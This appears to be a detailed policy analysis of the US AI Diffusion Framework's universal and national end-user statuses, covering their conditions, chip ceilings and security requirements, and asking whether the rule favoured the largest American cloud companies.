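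The company had to report every equity stake or loan from a company headquartered in Tier 3 or from anyone on the main American blacklists. If its shares traded mainly on an exchange in a Tier 1 country, it could leave out holdings below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, which meant $1 million for any company worth more than $100 million. A company worth $1 trillion would have had to look for Chinese holdings as small as 0.0001% of its shares, which sounds nearly impossible for a stock that trades all day. A private company had no reporting minimum, but it would at least know who its investors were.

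A company with universal status could form joint ventures and otherwise cooperate with Tier 3 companies, but it had to notify the government of each arrangement. It also had to follow American rules on outbound investment, which restrict financing of certain Chinese technology companies, as if it and all its subsidiaries were American. This added little for an American company, but a Japanese or French applicant would have had to apply those rules to its investments worldwide.

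The supply-chain duty was stricter still. An applicant had to demonstrate that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on certain products, and a plan to phase them out was not enough. The duty covered advanced AI chips and networking equipment made by companies from Tier 3, as well as equipment and services on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security risks.

### Security and staffing

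Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the requirements in three of the paragraphs, which covered the security of buildings and data, cybersecurity for AI, and staff. When applying for the status, they had to certify that they would meet that deadline.

Data centres had to meet at least FedRAMP High, the set of controls from the US government's standard security catalogue that cloud providers must meet to hold federal agencies' most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. BIS added physical requirements: no windows in the core server areas, compliance with parts of a Defense Department building standard, and either guards patrolling at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Data centres also needed measures against tampering and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

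BIS did not specify whether these requirements covered all of a company's data centres or only those that received chips under its universal status. Complying with the broader reading would have been a very large undertaking for a hyperscaler with sites all over the world.

The cybersecurity paragraph required companies to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems and to keep logs of use. A company had to store the weights of the most advanced closed models on devices that held no other organisation's data. It also had to review every interface through which someone might reach the weights, work out how fast each one needed to send out data to function, and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could provide access only through a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one for running or fine-tuning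 the model.

To see how this works, take a model whose weights fill one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the critical rate is

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

That is a modest internet connection, so almost any interface that serves many users would exceed it and need the narrow design. Weights held in a Tier 1 company's facility in a Tier 2 country were subject to all three deferred paragraphs by the same January date.

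Staffing rules applied to everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. A company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service, or for an organisation on the main American blacklists. Former employees of ordinary Chinese companies could have access after additional vetting. The company also needed a programme for detecting insider threats.

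BIS took a risk by deferring these duties, because a company could have received approval in early 2025 and installed chips in existing foreign data centres months before the stricter security standards applied. But if BIS had made companies wait until they had rebuilt their sites, the status would have been useless for much of the period BIS was planning for.

### Reporting and inspection

Some other duties had no such delay. For each shipment, the company had to work with the chip supplier on a security plan, use vetted carriers, check the chips on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. It needed a verifiable procedure for disposing of old chips. It also had to make sure that nobody used its chips to support Tier 3 militaries or intelligence services, or for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. It could meet this duty only by checking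 on its customers, though it did not have to give BIS a list of them.

Companies had to report on two overlapping schedules. By 15 January and 15 July, a company had to report its stock of controlled chips and when it had received them. By 1 February and 1 August, it had to submit a full account of chips by facility for the whole corporate group, including chips it had lost, scrapped or sold. The second requirement appears to contain a drafting error, because its literal wording omits Tier 2 countries from the count of chips installed at each facility, although BIS had the most reason to want a count there.

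The company also had to keep records for five years, open them and its sites to inspection, and tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement.

### Which duties weighed more on small companies

BIS did not estimate the cost of these conditions. Its burden estimate for the whole rule covers only paperwork, which it expected to increase by 800 submissions. But the kinds of work involved suggest how the cost would vary with a company's size.

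Some compliance costs are much the same however many chips a company has. These include the costs of the application, the compliance staff, the insider-threat programme, following the outbound-investment rules, the review of interfaces and the four reports a year. Other costs come with each site, because a building with 500 chips needs guards or a perimeter alarm just as one with 50,000 does, and an assessor has to check both. Only the costs of shipping, inventory and disposal grow roughly in line with the number of chips.

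The geographic limits made this worse for small companies, because they had fewer chips abroad over which to spread the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the company-wide duties cost $10 million a year. A company with 20,000 H100-equivalents could have at most 5,000 in Tier 2 countries, so at that limit it would pay $2,000 a year for each. A company with a million could have 250,000 there and would pay $40 for each. The true cost might be far from $10 million, but the ratio would still be 50 to 1 if both companies reached their limits and had the same total cost.

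Not every duty fits this pattern. A multinational has more shareholders to trace, more joint ventures to report and more sites to secure, so its total cost of compliance would certainly be higher. Oracle, itself a large American cloud company, complained about the conditions. Previous business mattered as well as size. A company that already sold cloud services to federal agencies at the FedRAMP High level would have had much of the documentation and expertise it needed, though not necessarily at its foreign sites.

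### Losing the status

BIS could revoke the status, in one country or worldwide, if a company broke the conditions or refused to cooperate. It could also refuse the company's later licence applications and impose other penalties under export law. The committee could remove a company from the list by majority vote, though it needed a unanimous vote to add one.

BIS could also end a company's right to operate in a country under universal status through no fault of the company, if either the United States or the host government withdrew from an agreement between them on chip security. A cloud company planning to use a data centre for fifteen years would have had to weigh that risk. Supplement No. 10 contains no procedure for chips already installed when a company lost its status.

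### Whether anyone held it

It is unclear whether any company applied for or received universal status before BIS announced the framework's withdrawal in May 2025. No company appears to have announced either. This is only weak evidence that none applied, since BIS had planned to publish only the names of approved companies.

*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice dated 29 January, gave exporters a code, C76, to enter in the government's electronic filing system when shipping to a company with universal status. The notice did not name any eligible buyers but referred exporters to BIS's public list.

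Companies had little reason to apply early, since an American cloud company needed neither a licence nor universal status for its own data centre in Malaysia until 15 May. Early approval would have helped mainly in places where licences had been required since 2023, such as the Gulf, and only at sites named in the company's application. Sites added later were subject to a 180-day wait, which would have lasted until July even if the company had sent notice on 13 January, the day the rule took effect.

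The conditions remained in the regulations long after that. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still contained all 19 paragraphs in August 2026. BIS rescinded most of the framework three months later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports. By then BIS had started another list, which covered only the United Arab Emirates. Since July 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* has named eight American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that can receive advanced chips there without a licence.

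## What companies without universal status could do

A cloud company headquartered in Malaysia could not apply for universal status. If it wanted 20,000 H100-equivalents for a data centre at home, it could buy them gradually through small orders, get an ordinary licence, apply for national status, or rent the computing power. The chips would total about 317 million TPP, or roughly 5,300 of Nvidia's GB300s. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster big enough to use up a country's whole allocation would cost around $1 billion, which suggests about $400 million for this one.

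### Small orders and ordinary licences

Under the small-order exemption, the company could have bought about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year and would not have finished buying until 2036, long after its first chips became obsolete.

BIS set the limit for each owner of chips, not for each data centre, so a cloud company could have partly avoided it by hosting other people's chips instead of renting out its own. Twelve unrelated owners, for example, could each have bought a year's allowance and put the chips in the company's building. The wording seems to allow this, though BIS might well have objected if the cloud company had organised the purchases. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an illegal variant in which a company that has reached its limit buys through one that has not. BIS relied on buyers' own statements,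 and a seller rarely knows where chips go after delivery.

An ordinary licence was more realistic. The 20,000 chips would use 40% of Malaysia's allocation for 2025 to 2027, and BIS would presume approval as long as enough of the allocation remained. Two companies with the same plan could both get licences, but only about 9,900 H100-equivalents would be left for a third, even if nobody else in Malaysia had applied.

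The company would therefore want to apply early, but it needed a purchase order or similar contract first. CSIS pointed out that a company negotiating such a deal had no guarantee that any allocation would remain when it finished. CSIS expected companies to apply with contracts that were not really final to hold a place, which would make BIS's running totals less accurate. BIS also did not explain how it would choose between applications that arrived at about the same time and together exceeded the remaining allocation.

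The company could reduce this risk by building in several countries. If it put 5,000 chips each in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, it would draw on four countries' allocations, although it would need a separate licence for each. This would work for running models for local customers, but not for training a large model on a single cluster.

### National status

BIS intended national status for larger projects. Patel and colleagues give the example of a "national AI champion" that wants to build a big cluster in its own country.

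A company could apply if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3, including Tier 1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), describes eligibility in these broad terms. The regulation also admits companies merely "located" in an eligible country. Read literally, this wording includes a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but the conditions on Chinese ownership and influence would have excluded it.

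Each approval covered one country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed conclude that a company in Mumbai that wanted data centres in Kenya and Israel would need two approvals. A separate operator needed its own approval, as with universal status, but companies without universal status could use a local company as the operator.

BIS gave each company with national status a ceiling in each country:

| Period | Ceiling (million TPP) | H100-equivalents, rounded |
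|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

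The limits applied to a company's total installed chips, so a company with 40,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025 could add only 20,000 in the next quarter. Chips that failed, left the country or went to another owner no longer counted toward the total. The Malaysian company could have installed all 20,000 at once and had 320,000 by 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. If the lag was exactly a year, BIS must have estimated that cluster at about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026.

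BIS set no limit on the number of companies with national status in a country, and their chips did not count against the country allocation. Five such companies could together have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents in India in 2027, while all buyers who needed ordinary licences would have shared 49,900.

A company could also start with a licence and switch to national status later. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "company ABC" uses part of the host country's allocation until it gains the status, and after that only its own ceiling applies. BIS did not specify whether chips already licensed to the company would then stop counting against the country's allocation. Patel and colleagues warned that companies that kept buying while they waited for a decision could use up their small-order allowance, or much of the country's allocation, and then be turned down.

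### The conditions of national status

National status carried the same conditions as universal status, apart from the percentage limits and the 60-day notice. Hughes Hubbard & Reed describe this as foreign companies volunteering to come under American jurisdiction in exchange for chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly describes the larger supply as open to Tier 2 companies that cut their supply-chain ties with China. A Malaysian company whose network ran on Huawei equipment might have had to replace much of it before BIS would approve its application.

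The ban on military ties might also have been a problem. Hughes Hubbard & Reed read it as covering armed forces and intelligence services everywhere, not only those of embargoed countries. A national AI champion could then lose its eligibility by serving its own defence ministry, as such companies tend to do. But Microsoft and Amazon would also be ineligible under that reading, because they sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so BIS probably meant something narrower.

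The shared conditions required companies to get BIS's permission before training a frontier model in Tier 2. On the assumptions used earlier, 320,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. The small-order exemption and the country allocation did not include this restriction, although BIS could attach conditions to a licence. Patel and colleagues thought the restriction applied however a company got its chips. If they were wrong, the Malaysian company might have been freer to train a frontier model with an ordinary licence. The training would have taken about five months on 20,000 H100s.

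The Bureau of Industry and Security attached some requirements only to national status. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, and after approval it had to report its current customers every six months. A cloud company's list of potential customers is commercially sensitive, and CSIS lists having to disclose trade secrets to the American government as one drawback of applying.

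An applicant also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips respond to messages from secure servers nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds, it must be within about 200 kilometres of the city.

BIS promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days but made no such promise for national status. The review committee's general 30-day limit seems to cover both, but the limit would not help an applicant whose government still had to negotiate with the United States.

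### Whether a government agreement was necessary

The framework appears to contradict itself on whether national status requires a foreign government's cooperation. In the section on applications, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that assurances from the host country's government "may be sought" before it granted the status. But under paragraph 12 of the conditions, Tier 2 companies are eligible only if there is an "arrangement between their government and the United States". Hughes Hubbard & Reed treat the arrangement as compulsory, while Patel and colleagues call an agreement with the host country likely to be necessary.

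The two provisions are consistent if paragraph 12 concerns the applicant's own government and the section on applications concerns the government of the country where it wants to build. On this reading, the company from Mumbai could build in Kenya only if India had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could decide whether to ask Kenya for assurances as well. The Malaysian company was building at home, so both provisions concerned Malaysia's government, and paragraph 12 required an arrangement between Malaysia and the United States.

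The text therefore supports Hughes Hubbard & Reed's reading of national status for Tier 2 companies. This reading also matches the 2024 programme, in which BIS sought assurances from the applicant's own national government (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Paragraph 12 did not require an arrangement for companies from Tier 1, whichever status they applied for.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed conclude that companies with universal status also needed an arrangement with a country before they could operate there. But for those companies, paragraph 12 covers only the ending of an existing arrangement and doesn't require them to have one before operating.

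BIS did not define an "arrangement", so the Malaysian company could not tell whether an existing agreement between the two governments would qualify. If none did, the company could meet every security standard and still be ineligible until Malaysia and the United States made a new arrangement.

### Renting

The Malaysian company could instead rent 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would require no licence and face no ceiling. It could rent them in Malaysia from a company with universal status, or in Virginia or Frankfurt from any Tier 1 cloud company. The restriction on frontier training would still apply.

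Renting chips may be as good as owning them for a bank or a university, but a cloud company that rents them buys from a competitor and must resell the computing power at a price that covers the competitor's margin. It could instead lease its building to a company with universal status, but it would not run the chips. Either way, it would give up much of the business it had planned to build.

The 7% limit also restricted how much computing power companies with universal status could offer in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would already bring it to its limit.

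### The two statuses compared

| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1 | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent anywhere outside Tier 3 |
| Countries covered | All outside Tier 3, with one approval | One per approval |
| Ceiling in one Tier 2 country | 7% of the company's total computing power | 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
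| Ceiling across Tier 2 | 25% of the total | None |
| Entering another country | 60 days' notice, and 180 days' notice of each new data centre | A new application |
| Customer lists | No | Yes, in the application and every six months |
| Arrangement with the company's own government | No | Yes for Tier 2 companies, on the reading above |
| Extra conditions | None for the original approval, possible for new countries | Possible, depending on location |
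| Counts against the country allocation | No | No |

National status usually allowed more chips in a single country. For 7% of a company's fleet to match the 2027 ceiling, the fleet had to contain

5,064,000,000 ÷ 0.07 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

The figure was lower earlier, at about 571,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.4 million in the last, so the very largest companies might have done better with universal status at first. ML Strategies, a government-relations consultancy, quotes White House estimates that put the two limits in the same range, with 7% expected to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips" and national status allowing up to 320,000.

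The ceilings for national status also did not depend on how many chips a company had elsewhere. A company with national status in ten countries could have had 3.2 million H100-equivalents in Tier 2 in 2027 and none anywhere else. To have that many in Tier 2 under universal status, it would have needed a total fleet of 12.8 million.

A Malaysian company that obtained national status could have built more in Malaysia than most American companies could under universal status, which complicates the charge that universal status was a privilege. But an American company with universal status could enter ten countries with one approval and a series of notices, while the Malaysian company would have to apply ten times, submit its customer lists and possibly wait for several governments to give assurances. It also could not get national status unless its own government had an arrangement with the US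 government.

### Neoclouds and European cloud companies

Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples of companies that could use universal status. Formally, though, the American neocloud CoreWeave and its Dutch-based competitor Nebius could apply on the same terms. Both could also buy unlimited chips for Tier 1 data centres without a licence.

In Tier 2, neoclouds had more options than local companies but less room under universal status than the hyperscalers. If a neocloud wanted 20,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and its fleet was too small for that under the 7% limit, it could apply for national status. Under paragraph 12, it would not have to wait for a government arrangement, as its Malaysian competitor would, but it would have to hand over its customer lists. BIS did not explain whether a company could hold both statuses, but holding both would probably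 not have helped a neocloud exceed 7%, because that limit covered all the chips it owned. A neocloud would have had to choose between small sites in many countries and large ones in a few.

Patel and colleagues expected most of the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and G42, to be unaffected, because they would keep expanding in Tier 1 and get licences for Tier 2. This is plausible for CoreWeave and Nebius, but G42 is based in Abu Dhabi and could not use the Tier 1 exception. For anything beyond small orders, it would have needed a licence or national status, even for a data centre in France, so its growth depended much more on BIS's decisions than theirs did.

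The 50% limit did not apply to European cloud companies, but the other limits affected them within their own market because 17 of the European Union's 27 members were outside Tier 1. Under universal status, a French company with 50,000 H100-equivalents could have had 3,500 in Poland, while an American company with a million could have had 70,000. National status would have given both companies the same ceiling in Poland. A Polish cloud company could also have had that ceiling if its government had an arrangement with the United States, but it could not apply for universal status, whatever its size.

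## Whether the rule favoured the largest American cloud companies

Universal status favoured companies from the United States and its 18 partners over cloud companies elsewhere, such as those in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur. Patel and colleagues, writing for the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, went further and called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Regulatory capture usually means that companies have gained so much influence over a regulator that it serves them instead of the public.

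People who make this charge often treat three claims as one: that the companies wrote the rule, that officials meant to help them, and that the rule would have helped them. Any of these could be true without the others. Officials might favour a company that never asked for help, or help it by accident.

The claim that the rule would have helped is the easiest to test, because much of it comes down to numbers. The argument goes as follows:

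1. Buyers in Tier 2 would want more chips than the country allocations permitted.
2. Only companies from Tier 1 could hold universal status.
3. Few of those companies, apart from the hyperscalers, could live with its limits and fixed costs.
4. Licences and national status would be slower or less certain.
5. Foreign customers would therefore end up renting from the hyperscalers.

### Demand and the country allocations

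The argument is strongest in Malaysia, where Patel and colleagues had counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction. CSIS, using data from the same firm, describes growth from 100 megawatts in 2023 to a projected 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Nearly half of the 2027 capacity, or about 1.7 gigawatts, was meant for Nvidia's most advanced chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so this space could hold

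1,700,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 1.3 million H100s.

Malaysia's allocation was 49,900, enough to fill less than 4% of it. Newer chips would fill even less. The allocation would cover about 13,200 GB300s, which fit into 183 racks of 72 chips each and would use 24 megawatts at 130 kilowatts a rack.

Developers often announce more capacity than they build. But even if only a tenth of Malaysia's announced AI capacity had been built, it would have had room for more than twice the allocation.

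Few other Tier 2 countries were in this position. India had about 3 gigawatts planned, and a Brazilian developer had proposed a single campus of 4.75 gigawatts, although Patel and colleagues noted that such announcements often meet with scepticism. CSIS counted only four Tier 2 countries with more than 1 gigawatt of planned AI capacity, compared with nine of the 18 partners. In most other Tier 2 countries, buyers would probably never have used up the allocation, so the argument does not hold for them.

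Some of the Malaysian demand was also Chinese. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, more than a sixth of the country's projected capacity. The headquarters test would have barred ByteDance from buying the chips, but it could still have rented them. Patel and colleagues think BIS allowed this deliberately, since Washington can easily cut off a Chinese company that depends on American clouds. If so, part of the business the hyperscalers stood to gain would have come from the customers BIS worried about most.

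### Who could have used universal status

Only companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1 could apply for the privileged status, a much larger group than three hyperscalers. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast from the day BIS released the rule, the CSIS analyst Gregory Allen named the French AI developer Mistral as the kind of partner that could help a Tier 2 country get more chips.

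The hyperscalers could have met most of the geographic limits easily. Patel and colleagues expected all the major ones to keep well over half of their computing power in the United States, and well over three-quarters in Tier 1, for the next few years. They also expected Meta to qualify and thought the application would not be onerous.

On the *Lawfare Daily* podcast two days after the rule's release, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued that the rule made sense but conceded that new and smaller providers would find its security requirements harder to meet (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). He said the big providers already met them, apart from perhaps a little extra work on protecting models.

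Cloudflare (2025), an American company that speeds up and protects websites from servers in more than 335 cities, similarly told the government that FedRAMP, the programme behind the security standard, was often "slow, costly, and burdensome". However, it was complaining about federal sales and did not mention universal status. It also asked for licence exemptions for American companies sending chips abroad for their own use, up to a threshold of total processing performance (TPP). Cloudflare evidently did not object to privileging American companies, as long as they did not need an enormous fleet of chips to benefit.

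Patel and colleagues also thought cloud companies would bear the cost of monitoring clusters of 10,000 chips or more, to make sure that no customer was training a frontier model for China. Monitoring would make it very hard to promise customers confidentiality. But the hyperscalers would have had to do this too, and they had more large customers to monitor. The duty would have favoured them only if monitoring software cost about the same to develop for one cluster as for fifty.

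The prediction that the largest neoclouds would be unaffected is harder to reconcile with the charge of capture. If CoreWeave and Nebius could keep growing as before, the hyperscalers would gain little advantage over their most serious new rivals. But neoclouds relying on licences in Malaysia would have needed a share of the same 49,900 chips as everyone else, while Microsoft would not. The prediction therefore weakens the claim that the rule favoured the hyperscalers worldwide much more than the claim that it favoured them in Tier 2 countries.

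### Where the customers would have gone

A Malaysian company could apply for national status, with a ceiling that rose to 320,000 H100-equivalents, so the fourth step depends on how long approval would take. Even a short delay might matter, according to CSIS, because developers borrow billions to build a data centre and expect tenants to start paying soon after it opens. If the owner is still waiting for national status by then, the loan payments fall due with no revenue to cover them. CSIS expected such owners to lease their buildings to Tier 1 companies that could install chips immediately.

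"Immediately" is too strong, since a company with universal status had to observe notice periods before expanding abroad. If BIS could approve an applicant for national status in the same time, the hyperscaler would have had no head start. Still, for the owner, the end of a notice period was more certain than the outcome of an application to four departments. A hyperscaler might also have used the owner's predicament to negotiate a lower rent.

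The rule would have made it easier for some Tier 2 buyers to obtain chips. Buyers in the Gulf had needed a licence for any quantity since 2023. CSIS thought that the United Arab Emirates, which already had an understanding with Washington, was well placed to obtain national status for its companies. Local competitors of the hyperscalers in the Emirates might therefore have done better under the framework than under the previous rules.

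The 7% limit also restricted how much demand the hyperscalers could take over. Microsoft's existing plans would already have brought it to the limit in Malaysia, so Patel and colleagues concluded that it could not fill the data centres that others left empty. The industry as a whole could have built more there. CSIS cites a projection that American AI laboratories and hyperscalers would deploy 14.3 million AI chips in the United States. If every company had built up to the 7% limit in Malaysia, together they could have put about a million chips there, though many would have been weaker than an H100. That is not far below the 1.3 million that Malaysia's AI data centres might have held, but every company would have had to choose Malaysia for its largest Tier 2 site.

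Other customers might have gone to a Tier 1 country. CSIS expected Australia to gain the most, with about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity within reach of Southeast Asian customers. Australia's three leading colocation companies build mainly for hyperscalers, so customers who moved there might well have ended up renting from the same three American cloud companies. Customers could also have rented chips in the United States for training, since a network delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for that work.

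The fifth step is therefore plausible for Malaysia and perhaps India, but the hyperscalers would gain a larger share of a business that the rule might have shrunk. Patel and colleagues judged the rule a net positive for American hyperscalers, though they expected it to make those companies less keen on large projects abroad.

### Why Oracle opposed the rule

Oracle, a large American cloud company, could have applied for universal status, but it was one of the rule's fiercest critics. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, published three posts against the rule between December 2024 and February 2025. In the second, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he predicted that the framework would be one of the most destructive regulations ever to hit the American technology industry.

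Glueck's main objection was that AI chips had become an ordinary part of cloud computing. Banks use them to detect fraud and hospitals use them to improve care, and hundreds or thousands of data centres hold some, in numbers too small to threaten anyone. He argued that BIS was regulating nearly all commercial cloud computing worldwide, for the first time, to control a few dangerous uses. He accepted controls on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and on developing frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence, but he thought BIS could have restricted a defined set of users with very large numbers of chips. He did not think anyone could secretly divert or assemble that many, because the largest data centres use too much power to hide.

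This argument is reasonable for huge clusters, but it does not cover smuggling in small batches. It also leaves out Chinese companies that rented large clusters, which they did not need to hide because renting was legal.

Glueck was also scathing about universal status, writing that it "shackles" companies to BIS in perpetuity. Oracle had found the FedRAMP High process demanding. Most commercial data centres, even in the United States, did not meet the standard and had no reason to, since they held no government data. Glueck listed practical questions that BIS had left open, such as whether replacing old chips would count towards a country's limit, and what would happen to chips that a cloud company had installed on a bank's premises.

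Heim's view that the big providers already met the requirements appears to contradict this. Both could be right if Heim was describing the companies' abilities and Glueck was describing the condition of individual sites. An operator that knows how to run a FedRAMP High data centre in Virginia still has to pay for guards, staff vetting and an annual audit in Johor. These costs rise with each foreign site, so on Glueck's account the security rules would have been a heavy expense for the big providers as well as a barrier to their rivals.

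Some of the post was out of date within days, because Glueck wrote it on 5 January about a draft of the rule. The post said that country-wide caps made the small-order exemption almost useless, but the published rule applied the cap to each buyer. It also said companies would have 60 days to comply, but BIS allowed 120. The claim that the rule would shrink American companies' global chip market by 80% was implausible even for the draft, because according to CSIS, more than 75% of AI data-centre capacity was in Tier 1, where American and allied companies could buy freely.

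None of this fully explains why Oracle was so much angrier than Microsoft. The location of its data centres probably does. CSIS reports that Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably exceed the 7% limit, and Patel and colleagues described it as "way over the limitations". Glueck gave no figure for the share of Oracle's computing power in Tier 2. But a rough calculation shows the problem. If Oracle spent the same proportion of its investment on chips everywhere, the Malaysian project would fit within the limit only if Oracle had

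$6.5 billion ÷ 0.07 ≈ $93 billion

of comparable data centres worldwide. Microsoft, a much larger cloud company, expected to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in the whole of 2025.

Oracle could have applied for national status in Malaysia instead. If half of the $6.5 billion was for chips, it would have bought about 130,000 H100s at CSIS's price of about $25,000 each, which the ceiling for national status would have allowed by the second quarter of 2026. But Oracle would have had to disclose its customers and apply again for each further country, like any neocloud.

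Oracle's opposition is good evidence that the rule did not favour large American cloud companies in general. Supporters of the rule had apparently told Oracle that they were protecting American hyperscalers from global competition, and Glueck replied, "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way." But Oracle's opposition also fits quite well with the narrower claim that the rule favoured Microsoft, Google and Amazon, since limiting Oracle's growth in Malaysia would have weakened one of their competitors.

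### What Microsoft and Google wanted

Microsoft's first reaction was mild. Its president, Brad Smith, said he was "confident that we can comply fully" with the security standards and still serve customers around the world. In the CSIS podcast, Allen described this position as neutral or perhaps soft support.

Six weeks later Smith asked the new administration to change the rule, in a statement that The National (2025) reported on 27 February. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Smith wanted to keep the requirement that chips go to secure, certified data centres, but to remove the numerical limits and stop putting allies in Tier 2. He also asked for more money for the Commerce Department to approve companies faster and enforce the rule better.

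The complaint was that customers in Tier 2 had begun to doubt whether they could buy more computing power in five years' time. A company that moves its business to Microsoft's cloud needs that assurance. Smith gave the example of Poland, where Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion. That was less than 1% of the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend that year, so the 7% limit was not stopping the Polish project. Malaysia, which Smith did not mention, was the more pressing case.

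Microsoft planned to spend more than half of the $80 billion in the United States and said that a solid majority of its computing power would stay there, so the 50% limit did little to constrain it. Spending is only a rough guide to TPP, but if Microsoft's TPP had been distributed in proportion to its spending, the 25% limit would have allowed up to about $20 billion of that year's investment in Tier 2.

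The changes Smith asked for would have suited Microsoft better than the published rule, because they would have removed the limits on its growth and kept security costs that it could afford. Rivals would also have gained, since a Polish cloud company, for example, would no longer have faced a country allocation, but they would still have needed certification. A critic could fairly call Smith's request a better example of a large company seeking a favourable rule than anything in the framework itself. Smith's stated reason was that certification reduces the risk of chips reaching China, which is true.

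Google was more hostile to the framework. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted to the White House in March, it argued that the framework might impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It supported the security goals and promised a detailed analysis by the May deadline for comments. Fortune (2025) summed up Google's position as not liking the rule at all.

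So one of the three supposed winners opposed the rule and another wanted it changed, but the companies could still have gained market share from it. Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft would have sold 30 units of computing power in a market of 100 without the rule, and sells 25 in a market of 60 with it. Its shareholders would notice the fall in sales, while competitors and foreign governments would notice that its share had risen from 30% to 42%.

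On *Lawfare Daily*, Heim suggested that companies were complaining unusually loudly because a new administration was about to take office and might listen. Heim thought Microsoft had little to complain about and imagined telling Smith that "this is a fantastic deal".

### The case for relying on large clouds

According to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), the officials who designed the rule wanted American cloud companies to play a special part as gatekeepers, controlling access to AI chips in countries where Washington feared diversion to China. They hoped that vetted local companies would do the same job through national status.

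Their model was an agreement with G42, the Emirati AI company. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and in exchange it got access to Nvidia chips. Officials considered the agreement a success, but it had taken months to negotiate. They did not want to repeat the process for every country and large project, so they looked for a standard approval that could replace much of the case-by-case licensing. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, added on the podcast with Frazier and colleagues that companies could now read the conditions in a published rule. Officials had previously negotiated them in private.

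Heim made the argument about trust most directly, saying he would rather have Microsoft build a data centre in the Emirates than a state-backed local company. The US government has more power over American companies, which is a good reason to check them less closely than unknown ones. But it is a weaker reason to bar a Polish company from universal status however good its security, since BIS could have judged applicants individually.

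Heim also pointed out that American hyperscalers already dominated the market. They owned most of the world's AI computing power, and European governments already ran their offices on Microsoft's software. On this view, the rule would have preserved a position that the companies had won for themselves. The general picture is right, since the Carnegie Endowment put almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters on American soil in May 2025. But this figure doesn't show who owned the clusters abroad. In India, according to CSIS, much of the planned capacity had ties to American hyperscalers. The defence is weakest in Malaysia, where the rule would have mattered most, because the country had a large pipeline for ByteDance and a $4.3 billion project by Nvidia and the local conglomerate YTL.

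Approving a company for universal status could replace dozens of licence applications, which would have helped BIS because it had few staff for its growing duties. But BIS could have offered this saving to anyone it trusted, and companies with national status received it only within one country.

It is fairly clear from this that officials meant to help American and allied cloud companies compete with those from Tier 2. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists the strong position of Tier 1 computing providers among the rule's strategic implications. Rhodium Group infers in *Silent Saboteurs* that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The White House had said much the same when it spoke of "American rails".

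There is less evidence that officials meant to favour three companies over smaller American ones. BIS let applicants submit a plan if they had no track record, and it imposed the 50% limit only on American companies. According to Winter-Levy, officials worried that technology companies would move too much American computing power to countries that were neither allies nor democracies. They evidently did not trust the hyperscalers to keep it in the United States voluntarily.

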